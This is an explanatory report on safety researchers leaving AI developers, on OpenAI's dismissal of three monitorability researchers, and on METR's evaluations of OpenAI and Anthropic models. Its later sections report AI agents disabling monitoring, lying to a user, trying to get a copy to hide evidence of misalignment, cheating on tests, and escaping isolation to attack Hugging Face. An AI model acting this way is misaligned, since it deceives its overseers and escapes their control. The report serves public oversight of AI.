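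Credibility is a separate motive from freedom to publish. Barnes wanted a neutral organisation to develop tests, and Brundage thought his employer's name made people doubt him. More permissive publication rules at OpenAI would not have addressed either concern. Researchers also leave to influence policy. Brundage wanted to do advocacy as well as research because he thought some good ideas were held back only by a lack of awareness or political will, and Benton hoped that better public information would create that will.

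Distrust of leadership is harder to document, because few people mention it in a farewell post. One former OpenAI employee later wrote that untrustworthy leadership, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant factor in leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in early 2026, was less specific. ABC15 reports that he found it difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI, citing concerns about governance, and started a competitor.

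Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon described a pressure to race. An outside evaluator with enough access might detect when that pressure leads a developer to skip a test or weaken a safeguard, but can't remove the pressure itself.

### The people who stay

People who leave a developer are not a random sample of its staff, and those with a serious complaint are more likely to write about it. Newspapers also list people who have left AI companies over safety, as Rai (2026) did in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, but nobody keeps a list of those who considered leaving and stayed. Zarkesh himself wrote that not many people leave Anthropic. That could mean that most of its staff are content, that they think they can do more good inside, or that they don't want to give up the pay.

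Researchers who leave can also withhold information because they are bound by confidentiality or choose to be discreet. Carlini told his Google colleagues how DeepMind could improve its process but saw no compelling public interest in publishing the details. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that restricted criticism of the company. Tact may also affect what researchers write when they leave. In his farewell post, Brundage thanked several people for comments on earlier versions, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but readers can't tell whether those comments changed anything.

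Fortune (2025) mentions reports that Google DeepMind used non-compete clauses to keep some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Such a clause could make a non-profit more attractive for reasons unrelated to independence. A non-compete probably doesn't explain Engels's choice, since he had offers from two rivals.

Financial interests can make a departing researcher more or less believable. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up a large potential reward. But four months is a short time to judge a company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to criticise Anthropic, yet he described it as the more responsible of the two.

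Some researchers share Coxon's fears but don't resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and stayed. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, wrote that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% and had worked on the problem for almost a decade. According to Benton, many safety researchers at developers feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

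Brundage made a more positive case for staying. When he left OpenAI, he still recommended it to most people who might work there, especially in safety and security. He argued that people at the companies made many of the decisions about frontier AI, so employees could influence those decisions through their work and the company's culture. Staff who stay can also support outside scrutiny. Kahn reported that current and former employees of frontier developers have donated to AVERI.

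Zarkesh's letter is a reason to be careful with the views of both current and former employees. He did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic and spent three months talking to people elsewhere. Employees have an incentive to believe that their work does good, and people who have given up a prestigious job have an incentive to believe that they were right to leave. Some of Zarkesh's opinions may also come from the critics of the company he spoke to during those three months. His account of what he saw at Anthropic is stronger evidence than his judgement of the company's overall effect on the world.

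### Evaluators who join developers

Researchers also leave outside organizations for developers. Kahn noted that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. METR has gained staff from developers, including the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI's Economic Research team, but it has also lost staff to them.

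Thomas Kwa left METR for OpenAI in 2026, after METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack. Just before he started, he said publicly that he wanted to find out whether recursive self-improvement was imminent and to tell the world. He thought he could model it better at OpenAI than at METR. But he thought the average research engineer could do more good at METR than at OpenAI or Anthropic, and he would have turned down developers' offers for many other roles. He also thought OpenAI lacked the strategic awareness and thoughtfulness to build superintelligent AI responsibly.

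Several people who replied to Kwa thought he was making a mistake. Some argued that a good model of self-improvement would show OpenAI how to achieve it faster. Others suspected that the company wanted a well-known METR researcher to produce an impressive chart for investors. Kwa answered that, as far as he knew, nobody in his seven interviews had asked for such a chart, and that money was not his main reason for taking the job.

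Another reader argued that if a job at an evaluator such as METR is a good route to a job at a developer, the evaluator's staff have an incentive to write reports that developers like. Kwa's case is weak evidence of this, since he criticised OpenAI in public before his first day. But the incentive doesn't depend on his character, and an evaluator's conflict-of-interest rules need to cover its employees' next jobs as well as its income.

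Kwa took some precautions against losing his independence. He published his opinions before he started, partly because they might be harder to express later. He said he had signed no non-disparagement agreement, although his offer letter referred to internal policies he could not read before signing, including one on conflicts of interest. He drafted a list of conditions under which he should quit. He also considered asking a committee of friends to judge whether his work was doing harm, but thought this would be difficult in practice.

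Kwa's most specific condition for staying in his job was that his team be able to publish meaningful work within four to six months, or by roughly early 2027. Otherwise, he expected to quit or move to a more clearly beneficial job inside OpenAI. He had some indication that OpenAI's leaders wanted the team to publish something, but he did not know whether it would be meaningful.

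## Disputes inside developers over what may be said

A developer can shape what its researchers say without banning any findings. It chooses which questions to fund, so a company that doesn't study job losses has no results on them to withhold. Managers can also delay an unwelcome paper in publication review. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind because approval to publish had become much harder to get. Legal and communications staff may also have to approve a text. OpenAI required this even for a post by an outside organisation, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

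Confidentiality rules apply not only to papers but also to conversations with outside experts, shared documents and phone messages. An exit agreement can add a promise not to criticise the company after leaving. If a developer dismisses a researcher, the remaining colleagues may become more careful about what they say.

These powers have ordinary uses. Reviewers catch mistakes, lawyers protect customers' data, and any company may dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But a developer can also use the same powers to hide an embarrassing result.

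Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is a well-known early example. In late 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Google managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. The paper was published in 2021.

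### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy. Its four sources spoke anonymously, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this caution had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. He then joined METR.

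According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham described in a parting message to his colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED, so the public knows the message only through other people.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes, it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

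Managers could apply that principle by publishing a study of job losses and then working on a remedy, or by holding the study back until they had a remedy to announce with it. In the passage quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Kwon neither told staff to withhold papers nor ruled out withholding them.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the research covered possible disruption as well as benefits. His answer doesn't settle the complaint, because a larger team can still face stricter review.

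The reporting line gives the complaint some support. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. An executive with a strong interest in the company's reputation oversees research that could harm it. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, but one favourable result doesn't show that OpenAI selects what it publishes. An unfavourable study that OpenAI had blocked would be much better evidence, but neither eWeek nor Gizmodo mentions one.

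A developer could also gain from publishing gloomy research. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Whether or not he was right, a company that warns about AI can have its own reasons for publishing some results and not others.

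### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which can make up most of a person's wealth. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign and shared the details with a Vox journalist.

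Sam Altman responded that the provision "should never have been" in any of the company's documents, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. He said he had not known about it and should have. OpenAI also said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. But such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because an employee deciding whether to sign can't be sure that it won't.

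OpenAI then announced that it would remove the non-disparagement clause and the equity provisions from its exit agreements. On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024), OpenAI's change made the letter possible. Eleven of the group were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The group argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports.

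Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* lists four demands. The signatories wanted companies to:

- stop making or enforcing non-disparagement agreements;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- let employees share concerns with the public without retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit.

Ending non-disparagement agreements would not have been enough for the signatories. Employees could then have criticized their company, but the broad confidentiality agreements they also sign would still have stopped them from revealing the facts behind their criticism. Kokotajlo could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly, but he was not free to publish internal documents to support this. Platformer complained that the signatories called the company reckless without giving many details.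 Confidentiality may explain why, though it is also possible that they had little more to tell.

OpenAI told Techopedia that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. A company can agree to that much more easily than to the last demand, which could leave an employee to decide when a danger is serious enough to justify revealing a secret. An anonymous channel to the board avoids this problem, but it helps only if the board acts on what it hears. Techopedia also reported that most of the signatories from OpenAI did not give their names, so removing one clause had evidently not persuaded them that criticism was safe.

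### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* also reports his more serious claim that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security. If that is true, OpenAI punished him more severely for what it considered a breach of its rules because he had raised a concern.

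The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI. All three had worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, arguing that developers should preserve monitorability. Developers could lose it by building models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

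Much of what is known about the dismissals comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed in a draft that companies agree to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

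Greenblatt was also working on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR. Korbak messaged him through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had told colleagues he worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

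On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and they wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. On some of the phones they found chats with him set to delete messages automatically.

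A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. That day, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken its trust, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

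The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, and on 7 October a research executive responded in a memo to staff, saying that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers published their letter the next day. On 9 October, OpenAI answered in a longer statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not say what the breach was.

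The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, and gave none in writing. The table sets out their accounts and OpenAI's public comments.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
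| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment on Signal |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

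All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of The Information's article, which they say damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They mention rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never asked them about it. Greenblatt told the Journal he never gives confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

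The sequence of events gives OpenAI's account some support. The investigation followed a press report about one of the company's most closely guarded secrets, and security staff questioned other people too. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. The newsletter thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Korbak defends disappearing messages as a basic security practice, and many people do use them for that reason, but they left no full record that could clear the researchers or confirm the company's suspicions.

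Other details favour the researchers. The three had been among OpenAI's most prominent advocates of monitorability, outside scrutiny and slower development, and the company dismissed them at the same hour for what they say were different offences. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But it also told the Journal that it did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email, which she said was the only reason she had been given for her dismissal. OpenAI has not publicly explained what she did wrong.

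Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches and still punished them more harshly because of who committed them, as Aschenbrenner says happened to him. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to see the policies in force that summer, the evidence against each researcher, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Most outside commentators sided with the researchers, according to thezvi, but they relied heavily on the company's record and knew little about this case.

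It isn't clear what information was at issue. The Journal described a suspected leak about the internal designs of OpenAI's models, but *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Nolan also quotes a lawyer who doubts that whistleblower law protects disclosures to private safety groups. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Whether the three count as whistleblowers depends partly on facts that OpenAI has not released.

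### What the researchers asked for

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside experts. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI said it agreed with all three requests, but so far it has only partly met them.

Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from that promise. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat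 Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers still considered the terms a step back from Altman's promise. The agreements cover short projects, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack.

The researchers wanted OpenAI and other frontier companies to stop making changes that would further reduce monitorability for as long as they relied on it for safety. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability required an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI", and listed its own research on the subject, but it did not promise to give up any particular design. An industry-wide agreement makes sense because a company that acts alone could fall behind its rivals, but if each company waits for the others, none has to change anything.

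The request for open dialogue included a demand for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak said the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were written while it was under way. If he is right, he could have broken a rule that was not settled when he acted. OpenAI says the policies were clear and that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Publishing the rules would help the staff who have to follow them and help outsiders judge between these claims.

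The November agreements contain some rules, but they are restrictive. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps if the assessors already know whom to ask, but it does little for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

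Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's similar worry that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. Korbak and Wang are both describing other people's fears, and both have a grievance against the company. Still, not knowing what their colleagues did wrong is enough to make employees more cautious, even if they don't believe the dismissals were retaliation.

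### Secrets and rules at other companies

OpenAI does have valuable secrets. A few weeks before the Journal's report, the authorities had arrested a Saudi national on suspicion of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. On 27 November, OpenAI accused Apple in court of obtaining plans for an unreleased device from a man who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI. The claim is unproven, and Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that, in the same filing, OpenAI objected to Apple's access to former employees' personal devices. That objection is a little awkward for OpenAI because it also asked to see the three safety researchers' phones, although they were still employees at the time.

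The design of a model is an especially hard case because it can be both a trade secret and a safety concern. If a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, competitors will want to know how it works, and the public has an interest in knowing that the model is harder to monitor. A developer can often disclose the effect without revealing the method, for example by reporting how much of the model's reasoning people can still follow. OpenAI has released some of its own tests of monitorability, so it can evidently discuss the subject in public without giving away its designs.

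Anthropic draws a similar line. In October 2026 it announced that METR staff would get access close to an employee's, and that its own employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic researcher who discussed a secret architecture with METR could therefore be in trouble too. The difference is that Anthropic had announced the exception in advance.

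More is publicly known about OpenAI than about its competitors, so the public evidence can't establish which developer restricts its researchers most. A company may look better because fewer of its employees talk to reporters. At Google, Gebru and Carlini both complained about the approval of papers, several years apart. Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh criticised Anthropic after leaving it and did not say that it had stopped them from publishing, but two people's accounts can't establish how the company treats its researchers in general. For Meta, Platformer offers only a general comparison to earlier episodes in which social media companies hired idealistic staff to build safeguards.

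### When developers publish bad news

Developers do publish findings that make their own models look bad. In early October 2026, within days of the dismissals, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In one case, Astra lied to a user about having done so, according to The Hans India. About a month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both findings supported the concerns that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had raised, so whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI was publishing some of the evidence that monitoring was getting harder.

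Anthropic has also published criticism of its own work, such as METR's review of its first sabotage report. It would have had little reason to release the review if it only wanted good publicity.

But a developer that publishes some bad news may still withhold the rest or publish it late. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

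California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a broader accusation in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges it then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports.

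The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to publish less. According to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He is entitled to use these reports, and the public may be safer if he wins, but the company's lawyers will have a stronger argument for refusing the next time a safety researcher wants to publish a similar result.

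## What outside evaluators have reported, and on what terms

Researchers at a developer need its permission to publish, and outsiders who see confidential material usually need some form of permission too. METR's publications are probably the most detailed public record of outside work with such material. They generally describe what the developer provided and what it could remove from the publication, so readers can compare the terms of different evaluations and see what METR added to the developer's account.

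### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

In August 2025, METR examined whether GPT-5, or a model likely to follow it soon, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new methods. First, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Second, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist".

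The checklist covers facts that an outsider can't easily test. Suppose a developer penalised a model during training whenever its chain of thought mentioned deception. The model might learn to stop mentioning deception while still deceiving people, and an evaluator who read its reasoning would be wrongly reassured. METR later published a similar checklist that it had given to Anthropic. It asks the developer to confirm, among other things, that:

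- it has not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability;
- it has not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning;
- it has not seen the model do badly on purpose in tests;
- METR's access is good enough to get results close to the best the developer has seen.

OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results, but METR was still relying on the company's word. The public knew even less, because the cuts Sato listed included details of the checklist. He still thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the report.

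### Anthropic's first risk report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to contribute substantially to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions of their own accord. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations its safety policy might later impose.

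METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR checked the risk report's argument. On 20 August, Anthropic gave METR a full draft with its proposed redactions marked. It later provided its internal review of the draft, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to METR's questions.

One of those questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first indicated in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It later published information about the problem in a system card. This is good evidence that an outsider can improve what a developer tells the public, even without running its own tests.

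METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's employees. The company asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The revisions improved the report, but anyone who read only the final documents would have underestimated how much METR had objected to. For each of its next two reviews, METR published one version based on the report it first received and another that accounted for Anthropic's changes. It recommended that readers use the first version.

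Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from the risk report. METR asked four questions about the redactions:

- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
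- Did the missing information matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They covered how it filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the status of its internal research. METR asked for a summary of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4. METR thought it was right to keep the estimate secret, but said that the estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

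### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was very low, but is more critical of the reasoning. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals during testing, because it expected the model to recognise artificial tests.

METR had its own evidence for this doubt. In its time-horizon tests, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though differences in the setup and checks make the comparison rough. Preliminary results also suggested that the previous model could sometimes evade monitoring when it could not write out its reasoning.

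METR also disclosed methodological issues that Anthropic had mentioned only in private. They affected Anthropic's experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work. Anthropic told METR that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. That was slightly reassuring about the model, but it made METR more concerned that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

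Anthropic made five redactions and gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside, but that the redactions overall removed little that would help the public understand the risk.

METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in the low estimate if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence exists only after a release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

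METR's May 2026 review covered a different danger, that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic based its low estimate mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

Three employees had initially said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then counted all of them as negative and presented the result as unanimous. METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, which is a small correction to that result.

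The wording of the survey was a larger problem. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50% chance", so those who thought the probability was 1% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 49%. The survey also said it would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" soon. METR thought this framing could have encouraged low answers. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

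METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that even if AI can't fully automate research, it could run every experiment while people choose the direction, and progress could still accelerate dramatically.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. The review offered a useful criticism of Anthropic's methods, but it took two months, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

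### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of the report. Its first review, on misalignment, appeared on 20 October. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarized it as questioning the methods while affirming that the risk was low.

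The second review, published on 5 November, was about automated research. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe it had reached this threshold. Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

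METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. That is just short of the threshold, but the gap is well within METR's margin of error. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

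Access to unreleased models was important to this result. The benchmark scores METR used included three internal models, which The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. thezvi argues that the acceleration is much harder to see in the public models alone.

METR was cautious about the estimate. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report some disagreement within METR's team. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

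Anthropic removed much more from this review than from the earlier ones. Rodriguez reports that it redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

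McCandlish's second reason is serious, because an explanation of how to accelerate AI research could be dangerous. But it would justify removing almost anything that explained the result. Readers can give the conclusion some weight because METR has a record of criticising Anthropic, but they can't check the most important part of the argument. Publication also wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors might welcome faster progress even if other people found it alarming.

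### GPT-5.6 Sol and visible misbehaviour

METR had less success measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because its estimates of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

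METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. METR relied mainly on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect such open misbehaviour and was willing to report it, it would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that finding out whether it had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary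 evaluation before release does not provide.

The reassurance looks weaker in hindsight. Within three weeks, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's June post does not mention any. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had noticed the boards by then.

### The Hugging Face investigation

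On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents in which AI agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. METR wanted developers to record such incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth, The Decoder reports. Investigators would try to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it.

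METR agreed on terms with OpenAI the next day. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had then attacked Hugging Face.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six were close to ones in METR's proposal, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

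But the agreement left out some of the most important parts of the proposal. The investigators were not to establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were also out of scope.

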